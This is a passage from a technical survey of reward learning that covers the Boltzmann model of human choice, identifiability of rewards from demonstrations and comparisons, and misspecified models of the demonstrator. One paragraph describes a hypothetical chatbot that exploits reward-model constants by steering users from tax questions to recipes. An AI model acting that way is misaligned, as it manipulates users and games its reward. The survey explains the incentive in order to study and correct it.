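Near-copies are a bigger problem for demonstrations than for comparisons, because a writer always has many slightly different versions to choose from. Suppose we add a copy of Y with one comma changed, and writers still produce X 66.5% of the time but split Y's 24.5% evenly between the two versions. X is now 5.4 times as common as either version, which under the Boltzmann rule implies a gap of 1.69 between X and Y, while the raters' choices still imply a gap of 1. The extra 0.69 is log 2, and it arises only because the formula counts Y twice.

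Correcting for similarity doesn't always help. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm and inferred rewards by comparing each demonstration with a random sample of possible movements. With one demonstration at a time, their model usually gave more consistent results from sample to sample than the Boltzmann rule. But when they pooled all 12 demonstrations and used small samples, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent.

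### How much one choice reveals

One demonstration can tell an observer more than one comparison. If the person never makes mistakes, choosing X from a million possible responses shows that X is at least as good as each of the other 999,999, while choosing it from a pair shows only that it is at least as good as the other one. Demonstrations keep some of this advantage when people do make mistakes. Suppose an observer knows that the three rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but not which response has which. X starts with a one-in-three chance of being the best. That chance rises to 66.5% if a writer produces X, but only to 53.7% if a rater prefers X to Y, because Z might be better than both.

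The extra information depends on the writer having considered all the options, and the observer can't see whether she did. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and a taxi because both have worked before, and doesn't think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumes she considered the bicycle may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the errors it causes became a separate subject of research.

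They also simulated an algorithm that could request either a demonstration or a comparison, depending on which was expected to narrow down the reward more. The simulated person never made mistakes. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the reward was still very uncertain, and comparisons later, for working out the details. Ibarz and colleagues had used the same order in their Atari work.

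This order may be wrong for people who make many mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and the same for both. A careless person who is free to do anything will often do something that reveals little about her preferences. With a comparison, the algorithm can choose two options whose difference matters, so even an unreliable answer is useful.

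### Switching a robot off

Suppose a robot is about to carry a tray across a rug when its owner presses the off switch. A simple robot would stop and learn nothing from this. Jeon and colleagues treat the press as a choice between two options, pressing the switch and doing nothing. The grounding function maps pressing to the robot's movements so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. It maps doing nothing to the route that the robot was going to take. The press is then a comparison between two trajectories:

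P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(stopping) − r(continuing)))).

If β is 1 and the reward for crossing the rug is 3 lower than the reward for stopping, the owner presses the switch with probability 95.3%. If it is 3 higher, the probability is 4.7%. A robot that assigned these two cases equal probability before the press should afterwards assign 95.3% to the case where crossing is worse, and should avoid the rug in future even when nobody is near the switch.

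By the same reasoning, if the owner does nothing, the robot should become 95.3% sure that crossing is good. This inference is much less safe, because she may have been looking at her phone, in which case she never really had the option of pressing the switch.

Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to spoken instructions, to pushes on a robot's arm, and to a carpet with no signs of wear, which suggests that people have chosen not to walk on it. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities, using a suitable β for each.

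### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Researchers had often used the same β for every kind of feedback, or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the choice of β matters. They gave a person a known reward function to pursue and found the β that best explained her choices. Then they used this β to infer a reward function hidden from the algorithm.

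The tests used 10-by-10 grids of tiles in four colours, each colour with its own reward. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true one would, and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random. One simulated person was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. The average regret from this person's demonstrations was 0.37 with β set to 1 and 0.11 with the fitted β. An algorithm with a perfect model of both biases achieved 0.05. Fitting β therefore removed most of the avoidable regret, even though neither bias is random noise.

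However, fitting β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Comparisons may be a better way to learn from such people, because their mistaken beliefs can ruin a plan but don't affect how they judge two trajectories they have already seen in full.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the grid updated six times a second and participants who didn't press a key in time kept moving in the same direction. They could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. A fitted β gave significantly better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The clearest improvement came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback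 to request (p = 0.0001), because β then affected both what it requested and how it interpreted the response.

Seven people is a small sample, and the method requires participants to pursue a reward that someone else gives them. This is easy with coloured tiles, but it is hard to see how a researcher would tell a contractor exactly how much to value honesty and tact.

If β is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low rather than too high. Suppose a writer produces Z, the worst of the three responses, once. Under the true rewards, this has a probability of 0.186 if β is 0.5 and 0.090 if β is 1. If β is 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so an observer who assumes that value will reject the true rewards after one mistake. A β that is too low makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion, but if the writer never makes mistakes, the true rewards still fit her choices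 as well as any others do.

### The case for and against the Boltzmann rule

Jeon and colleagues defend the Boltzmann rule with an idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people settle for options that are good enough rather than finding the best. Suppose we know only how far a writer's average reward falls short of the maximum. Many patterns of choice would fit, and the Boltzmann rule gives the one with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest additional assumptions. In the three-response example, the writer's average reward is 1.575 out of a possible 2, and only β = 1 produces this average.

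This gives us a default assumption when we know nothing else about her. But someone who writes X 79% of the time, Z 21% of the time and never Y also has an average of 1.575. Perhaps she falls back on Z whenever she is tired. An observer who fits the Boltzmann rule to her responses will mistake this habit for a preference and conclude that Z is better than Y, as with the driver who took the back road out of habit.

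Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people make many kinds of systematic mistakes. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, misjudge very small and very large probabilities, and choose differently when only the description of the options changes. Many everyday problems are also too hard for anyone to solve optimally, so people use rules of thumb. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, similarly call for models that vary with the person and the context, and change over time.

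Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if we add each known bias to the model, we might still miss some important ones. They propose instead assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this view, a response that someone wrote after an hour's thought is better evidence of what she wants than one she wrote in ten seconds. The assumption also gives an observer a reason to reject the idea that people reliably choose what they like least, since nobody would need to put effort into that. Resource rationality could therefore be the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said was necessary, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it may solve the problem.

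Resource rationality and the Boltzmann rule can be compatible. As Cundy and Filan explain, earlier work had derived a version of the rule for someone who starts out indifferent between her options and has limited energy for finding out which is best. In that version, β reflects how much energy she can use. This leaves the practical question of whether one β is enough or whether it has to change with the task and the time available. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting β for the task already helps a good deal.

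Adjusting β can't answer another objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They argue that some options are good in such different ways that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal, adding a small bonus to one should make the person prefer it, and the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will at least become more likely to choose it. If the person can't compare the options, the bonus may make no difference. No single number for each option can represent this, however carefully we model the person's mistakes. The objection matters less for a choice between two routes to the airport, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to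 trade their values off against one another.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change the rule by applying it to a person's whole policy rather than to each action. Someone who has made a mistake in a given situation is then likely to repeat it there, as people with habits do. In their experiments, this predicted human behaviour better than the ordinary rule. They argue that if the ordinary rule can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't correctly recover an unknown reward. This is too strong as a general claim, because in Shah and colleagues' simulations the method that predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions worst also inferred the most useful reward. Still, if a model fails to explain behaviour when the reward is known, we have less reason to trust it to infer an unknown one.

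Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also combine the two kinds of data, but without β, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*. They look for all the rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal, then use each comparison to narrow this set. Their method makes no assumption about how the probability of a rater's choice depends on the gap in reward, but it does assume that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Like Ng and Russell's method in 2000, it needs an additional rule to exclude a reward of zero everywhere.

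## From 2021: which rewards the two kinds of data can tell apart

Different rewards can produce exactly the same data, so we could still learn the wrong reward even if the Boltzmann rule described people perfectly, we knew β, and we had unlimited data. Ng and Russell showed this for perfect demonstrators in 2000. From 2021, researchers worked out exactly which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish, and when this ambiguity does harm.

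### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. They assumed that the observer knows her policy, her discount and how the environment works. Under this model, she takes an action with probability exp(β(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))). Taking logarithms, writing out Q_soft and rearranging gives

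r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γ × the expected V_soft of the next state.

Her behaviour reveals the first term but not V_soft. Cao and colleagues proved that we can replace V_soft with any number in each state, and the resulting reward will still produce the observed policy. This is because, with n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one number per state undetermined.

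In a small game, going left gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, while going right gives 8 at once and ends the game. If γ is 0.9, left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 8, so with β = 1 a player goes left 73% of the time. An observer who sets V_soft to zero everywhere gets a reward of −0.31 for the first step left, −1.31 for going right and 0 for the second step on the left. This reward reproduces the player's behaviour exactly, but it is only the logarithm of the probability that she takes each action, similar to the degenerate planner and reward pairs of Mindermann and Armstrong.

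The mistake leads to wrong predictions when her circumstances change. If she becomes less patient, so that her γ falls to 0.5, left is worth only 5 to her, and she goes right 95% of the time. The observer's reward still predicts that she will go left 73% of the time, because none of that reward is delayed and so a lower γ doesn't affect it. This is why Cao and colleagues wanted to find the actual reward. They cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when policy does.

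They also proved that two demonstrators can be enough. Call the three rewards in the game r₁ (first step left), r₂ (second step left) and r₃ (right). The observer can work out from the patient player's choices that r₁ + 0.9r₂ − r₃ = 1, and from the impatient player's that r₁ + 0.5r₂ − r₃ = −3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4r₂ = 4, so r₂ is 10 and r₃ is 8 more than r₁. Only a constant added to both r₁ and r₃ remains unknown, and it affects no choice. In general, two demonstrators with different discounts or in different environments determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two situations differ enough. However, the observer has to know both discounts and that both people want the same things.

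Later work has extended the first result to wider settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves a version for continuous states and actions.

### How a deadline helps

One demonstrator in one environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward if she has a deadline. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the result of every action is certain and the reward for an action doesn't change over time. As the deadline approaches, she has less future to plan for. Her behaviour with one step left, two steps left and so on therefore gives some of the information that came from comparing the patient and impatient players.

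Kim and colleagues distinguished two levels of success in recovering a reward. In such a task, an observer can always recover the total reward of each path from a given start, up to a constant. Whether the observer can also recover the reward of each step depends on the layout of the environment.

In a maze of black and white rooms laid out like a chessboard, a mouse has to move to a neighbouring room every second. If γ = 1, adding 1 to the reward of every white room and subtracting 1 from every black one doesn't change the mouse's behaviour, because all paths of the same length from the same room pass through equally many white rooms, so their totals all change by the same amount. If the mouse can stay put in even one room, it can choose paths with more white or more black, and its choices reveal the difference between the two rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore advised neuroscientists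 who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which it can stand still.

Their proof assumes that the result of each action is certain. If the mouse ends up in a random room whatever it does, it will behave the same way whether or not one of the rooms contains cheese. Cao and colleagues extended the result to some environments where actions have random results, provided that different plans make the agent spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

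### Matching the data to the use

We don't always need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues made this precise by treating both the data and the use as functions of the reward. A data source f takes a reward and returns what the observer would see with unlimited data, such as a policy or the probability of every comparison. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the data can't distinguish the two rewards. A use g takes a reward and returns what we want from it, such as an optimal policy. The use is safe if

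f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Data are good enough for a given use only if the rewards we can't distinguish with them don't differ in ways that matter for that use. Anything we compute from an object also leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the object itself. For example, we can compute Boltzmann-rational choices from the Q-function, so we can't learn anything about the reward from those choices that we couldn't learn from the Q-function.

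Skalse and colleagues described the ambiguity of each source by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. Two kinds of change matter most. Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step. Along a path, the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …,

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount. In the game, let Φ be 10 at the point halfway along the left path and 0 elsewhere. The first step then pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second pays 10 − 10 = 0. The left path is still worth 9.

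S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, each with a reward of 1, we can change the rewards to 2 and 0.

In the table below, a fragment is any part of a trajectory, down to a single step or no steps at all.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
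|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
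| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, also any change that keeps single steps in the same order and zero at zero | Not always |

Maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations leave the same aspects of the reward undetermined as Boltzmann-rational ones, even though the two models can predict different behaviour for the same reward. The noisy rows are for an observer who knows β. If she doesn't, the noisy data don't determine the scale of the reward either.

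The results are reassuring for a system that will stay in the environment where it learned. Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine the order of all policies from best to worst, which is useful because training often stops before it reaches the best one. Optimal demonstrations don't determine this order. If a driver always takes the main road, for example, we can't tell whether she prefers the back road to driving into the river. Even with one state and three actions, there are only seven possible sets of optimal actions, which is too few to distinguish every way of ranking mixtures of the three.

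Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal slightly more about the reward than demonstrations do, because a rater sees where each action led and can say whether one result is better than another. A demonstrator chooses an action before chance decides where it leads, so her choice reflects only the average reward across the possible results.

### Why mistakes are informative

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that a Boltzmann-rational rater makes fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger, so her error rate measures the gap. If she prefers a step to nothing at all with probability p, its reward is

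R = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a rater prefers the step 73% of the time if its reward is 1 and 88% of the time if its reward is 2. A rater who never makes mistakes prefers it 100% of the time in both cases.

This matters when a machine has to take risks. Suppose it can press one of two buttons before the game ends. One gives a reward of 1, and the other gives either X or nothing with equal probability. A perfect rater prefers X to 1 and 1 to nothing, whether X is 1.5 or 3. But the gamble is worth 0.75 on average in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so we can't tell from these preferences which button to press. A Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 would prefer X to 1 in 62% of comparisons if X is 1.5, and in 88% if it is 3.

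Perfect raters can still reveal the size of rewards in some environments. If a player could also earn 1 on each of two steps, which is worth 1.9 at γ = 0.9, we could ask whether X is worth more. This is why the last row of the table depends on the environment. We could also ask raters to compare the gamble with a sure payment. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and the rewards on steps that nobody can reach. Using gambles to measure utility goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s.

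But noise helps only if it has the right form. If a rater presses the wrong button one time in ten however large the gap is, we can't learn the gap's size from her mistakes. Large gaps are hard to measure even under the Boltzmann rule, because mistakes become rare. With β = 1, a rater makes a mistake about once in 3,000 comparisons when the gap is 8, and once in 22,000 when it is 10. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

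### Judging part of a path

In the game, asking about fragments lets us tell the true reward from the shaped one. The left path gives 0 and then 10 under the true reward, and 9 and then 0 under the shaped reward. A player behaves the same way under both. A rater who compares the whole left path with going right also answers the same way, because she compares 9 with 8 each time. But if we show her only the last step on the left and ask whether it is better than going right, she compares 10 with 8 under the true reward and 0 with 8 under the shaped one. With β = 1, she chooses the last step 88% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the shaped one.

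Real experiments rarely include all the comparisons that the theorem assumes. For example, Christiano and colleagues never asked their raters to compare a clip with nothing. If both clips in every pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of each step doesn't change which clip has the higher total. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends. In a game that can end early, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to keep playing, and a negative one gives it a reason to lose quickly.

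The theorem also doesn't hold if raters look ahead, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors seem to have done. Such a rater might credit the first step on the left with the 10 that follows, and so report something like the shaped reward.

### When the environment changes

Because demonstrations are ambiguous, a machine can learn a reward that fits them but leads to bad choices in a new situation. Suppose a traveller takes a ferry that lands equally often at X and Y, depending on the tide, and each is worth 1 to her. A machine observing her learns rewards of 2 for X and 0 for Y, which fit her choices perfectly because they average 1. Then the harbour at X closes and the ferry always lands at Y. The machine now values the trip at 0, so it books her a bus worth 0.5 instead of the ferry, which is still worth 1 to her.

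Skalse and colleagues proved a very general version of this. For each action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the training environment, we can choose any expected reward we like. Whatever the true reward and the two environments are, there is a reward that fits the training data exactly as well as the true one and gives each of those actions the expected reward we chose in the new environment. The result applies to everything we can compute from a Q-function, including all three standard models of a demonstrator.

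The proof needs only two equations for each action. If x and y are the learned rewards for X and Y, they must satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 to fit the training data. Suppose the ferry will land at X 60% of the time in future, and we want the trip to look worthless. Then 0.6x + 0.4y must be 0, and the solution is x = −4 and y = 6. The equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ.

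A smaller change in the environment needs more extreme rewards. If the ferry will land at X 51% of the time, the solution is x = −49 and y = 51. The theorem shows that such a reward fits the data, but an algorithm biased towards moderate rewards is unlikely to return it. So the danger is greatest when the environment changes a lot, as it does when the harbour closes.

An example in Skalse's thesis can be retold with a robot that learns on a slippery floor and then works on a dry one. When the robot tries to go right on the slippery floor, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, and 3 and 1 for the two diagonals. Both average 1, and with similar values for the other directions they lead to the same behaviour there. On the dry floor, one makes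 the robot go right and the other makes it go left.

The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state, as when the reward for the trip itself depends on where the ferry lands. If the reward depends only on the present state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible, since taking the ferry has a single reward wherever it lands. Even then, the observer can still get the traveller's reward wrong. By Cao and colleagues' first theorem, the observer can assign the 2 and the 0 to whatever she does after landing at X or Y, and her choices at the dock will look the same.

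Comparisons of whole trips would avoid this mistake. Raters comparing a trip to X with a trip to Y would choose each half the time if both are worth 1, whereas rewards of 2 and 0 predict that they would choose X 88% of the time. These comparisons mainly leave potential shaping undetermined, which does no harm when the probabilities change, because the Φs cancel along every path. Comparisons are therefore the safer source for a system that will meet familiar results with unfamiliar probabilities. Neither kind of data gives any information about steps that were impossible in training and become possible later.

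Potential shaping can change the best choice if the discount changes. With Φ = −100 halfway along the left path, the first step gives a reward of −90 and the second gives 110, so going left is still worth 9 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, the same two rewards are worth only 7.9, so a machine using them would go right, although left is worth 8.9 under the true reward. Skalse proved in his thesis that any change of discount can reverse choices in this way if actions have any effect on what happens next. Noisy comparisons of fragments would rule out the shaped reward.

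### Adding more evidence

Watching people in several environments is the most direct remedy. If the ferry changes so that it always lands at Y, the traveller will take it rather than the bus 62% of the time with β = 1. The learned reward of 0 for Y predicts 38%, so a few dozen observed trips should be enough to show that this reward is wrong.

The new environment has to be different enough to help. If the ferry lands at Y 51% of the time instead of 50%, the true reward predicts she will take it on 62.2% of trips, and the wrong one predicts 61.8%. We would need about 40,000 trips before the difference reached two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warned that their two-demonstrator result is fragile for this reason when the equations are nearly the same.

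*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, measures this difference as an angle. The changes to the reward that demonstrations can't detect in one environment form a flat space, like a sheet of paper in a room. With two environments, only changes that lie in both spaces stay hidden. If the spaces cross at a wide angle, a small error in the data leaves a small uncertainty about the reward, but if they nearly coincide, the same error leaves a large uncertainty. The spaces always share one direction, because demonstrations can't detect a constant added to the reward, so the paper uses the second angle. The wider that angle is, the better the learned reward works in any other environment. With only one demonstrator, an earlier result by the same researchers rules out exact transfer even to slightly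 different environments, unless we restrict which rewards are possible.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these angles to develop algorithms that choose what to observe. This should work well in a simulator, where an engineer can change the environment freely. It seems harder to do with a real traveller, because features such as the harbour can't easily be moved. The theorems also assume that people want the same things everywhere, which may not be true.

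Economists usually add an assumption instead. Rawat and Rust cite the result that demonstrations determine the reward exactly if we know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In the game, we might let the player quit halfway along the left path and assume that quitting is worth 0. The shaped reward would make quitting worth −10, so we could reject that reward. The assumption works because behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the assumption adds one equation per state.

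But if quitting halfway really is unpleasant, the assumption is wrong. The error then spreads to the other rewards, and we can't detect it from the demonstrations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats such an assumption as a way to pick one of the rewards that fit. That reward is enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, but not to work out what they want.

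Mixing kinds of data is a third option. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone whenever each rules out a reward that the other allows. For example, knowing every Q-value rules out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while knowing the total reward of every trajectory rules out S′-redistribution but not all potential shaping.

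The most obvious mixture, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, doesn't meet this condition if both come from the same environment, because the comparisons can rule out every reward that the demonstrations can. With unlimited comparisons, demonstrations would therefore add nothing. But the theorems don't cover how quickly data narrows down the reward, and demonstrations still saved time in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari work because the raters gave only a few thousand answers.

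*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to one another, where finding the exact reward can be impossible. It pursues the sometimes easier goal of finding a reward that leads to the same best responses as the true one. Even this can fail if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Comparing answers to one prompt

Some of these problems don't arise with language models. When a model adds a token, the result is certain, so there is no chance outcome over which to redistribute reward. But there is another ambiguity, because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. We can therefore add any number c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, without changing any of these comparisons.

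Liu and colleagues similarly argue that comparisons can identify only the parameters of a reward model that affect differences in reward. For instance, if the reward is a weighted sum of features and one feature records whether the prompt is about medicine, that feature's weight cancels out of every comparison.

This is harmless in the standard pipeline. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y)/λ), so adding c(x) to the reward multiplies this expression by the same factor for every answer to a prompt, and the factor cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. We can also compare two chatbots by their average reward on the same prompts, because both averages contain the same constants.

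Comparing scores across prompts is less safe. If a reward model gives a poem 3 and a medical answer 1, we can't conclude that the poem is the better answer. A company that hides every answer scoring below 2 may be hiding medical answers because of a constant that no rater judged. In practice the constants come from how the network happens to generalise across prompts, so they may look sensible, but the comparisons don't determine them.

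The constants can also create a false incentive in a conversation, where one answer affects what the user asks next. Suppose a reward model scores every answer about recipes 3 points too high relative to answers about tax. A chatbot trained to maximise the total over a conversation would gain 3 points each time it steered a user from tax to recipes. Collecting more comparisons of single answers would never correct this, but comparing whole conversations with the same opening prompt could, because the raters would see both the steering and its result.

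*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that even within one prompt, the reward model learns only the differences that the comparisons cover. If raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, adding a constant to the rewards of one group doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. The reward model may then score long answers higher than short ones, or the reverse, without any evidence from raters.

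Asking people for more than comparisons can close some of these gaps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives every answer both an average reward and a spread, to allow for disagreement. Comparisons alone can't determine both, so the paper proposes adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds. If rewards are normally distributed, the probability of clearing each threshold gives one equation, and the two equations determine the average and the spread. For example, if 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, its average reward is at the upper threshold and its spread is the distance between the thresholds.

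This also fixes the constant for each prompt, as long as raters apply the same thresholds to every prompt. Two broad thresholds may be easier to apply consistently than a fine scale, but a rater who is stricter about medical answers than about poems would reintroduce an unknown constant.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers instead of two, for people with several objectives. It characterises the rewards that would produce the same answers, then examines which guarantees still hold despite the remaining ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues did. The richer format makes fitting harder because the likelihood can have local maxima, so an algorithm may settle on a reward that isn't the best fit. The paper also notes that the reward is easier to identify if raters judge regret rather than the sum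 of the rewards they see.

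## From 2021: what a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the inferred reward

The identifiability theorems assume the observer has the right model of the person. Nobody has such a model of real people, who plan badly, misjudge their chances and give too much weight to the near future. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that such flaws often make behaviour more informative about the reward, provided the observer knows about them.

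### Flaws that reveal the reward

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so we can't check an inferred reward against it. They started with a planner that always takes the action with the highest Q\*, then changed one part of its calculation at a time, which gave eight kinds of flawed planner.

| Flaw | What the planner does differently |
|---|---|
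| Noise | Chooses by the Boltzmann rule instead of always taking the best action |
| Illusion of control | Thinks that likely results are more certain than they are (or, at other settings, less certain) |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion to their size, and may feel losses more than gains |
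| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Heavy discounting | Uses a γ that is too low |
| Short horizon | Plans only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and then more gently |

They tested these planners on 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. The observer had 64 possible reward functions to choose from and knew the kind and strength of the flaw. With 30 steps of behaviour, every flaw except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfect planner, and optimism helped most.

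This happens because a perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. In one small grid, a perfect planner always goes round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1. The observer can therefore learn something about the nearer square from her route that the perfect planner's route doesn't show.

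The effect also appeared in a driving simulation where a driver had to merge between two slower cars. There were four possibilities for how much she cared about keeping up her speed, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25%. The second column below converts the researchers' measure, log loss, into a probability. The last two columns come from another algorithm, which returns a single best-fitting reward.

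| Driver's planning horizon | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 is perfect) | Return from optimising the inferred reward (1 is optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever she cared about, so the observer learned almost nothing from her. A driver with a shorter horizon went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The similarity figures are probably too favourable, because the second algorithm's search started at the true weights.

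Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. As with the teaching demonstrations in cooperative IRL, this would help only if the robot's model of the demonstrator accounted for this behavior.

### Flaws the observer doesn't know about

When the observer instead assumed that every planner was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were much worse. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting beliefs.

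Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward of 1 because she can't see a reward of 4 further off. An observer assumes she saw both and compared them. If we ignore discounting and the risks on the way, the observer's model gives her choice a probability of about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion, under the true rewards. After one walk, the observer will therefore conclude that the nearer reward is at least about as good as the other.

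A roughly correct model avoided much of this damage. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the kind of flaw but misjudged its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse. But an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a flawed planner than from a perfect one.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), using the framework of Jeon and colleagues. Skalse and Abate cite the paper as showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

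For example, suppose the driver who has never heard of the shortcut takes the main road on 73% of mornings and the back road on the rest, and the observer assumes she knows all three routes. After 100 mornings without the shortcut, the observer can be 95% confident that she would take it less than 3% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the observer then infers that the shortcut's reward is at least 3 lower than the main road's, which is three times the true gap between the two roads she uses. After 1,000 mornings, this minimum gap rises to 5.5. More data makes the observer more confident in the error, because under the observer's model only a very low reward can explain why she never takes the shortcut.

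### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that the person really follows. If her true reward is R\*, the observer sees the behaviour g(R\*) and looks for a reward R_H that explains it, so that

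f(R_H) = g(R\*).

The model f is robust to g if every R_H that satisfies this equation is close enough to R\*. The full definition also requires that f works when it is correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f. Skalse and Abate used two standards for "close enough". The weaker requires R_H and R\* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

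| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational on Q\* | Any, as long as the person's likeliest actions in each situation are exactly the optimal ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong noise weight, this model's counterpart of β |

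The optimality model can't allow for mistakes because it assumes everything the person does is optimal. A Boltzmann observer ranks the actions in each situation by how often the person takes them, so it infers that her most common action is the best one. This is correct for anyone who takes the best action most often, whatever the pattern of her mistakes.

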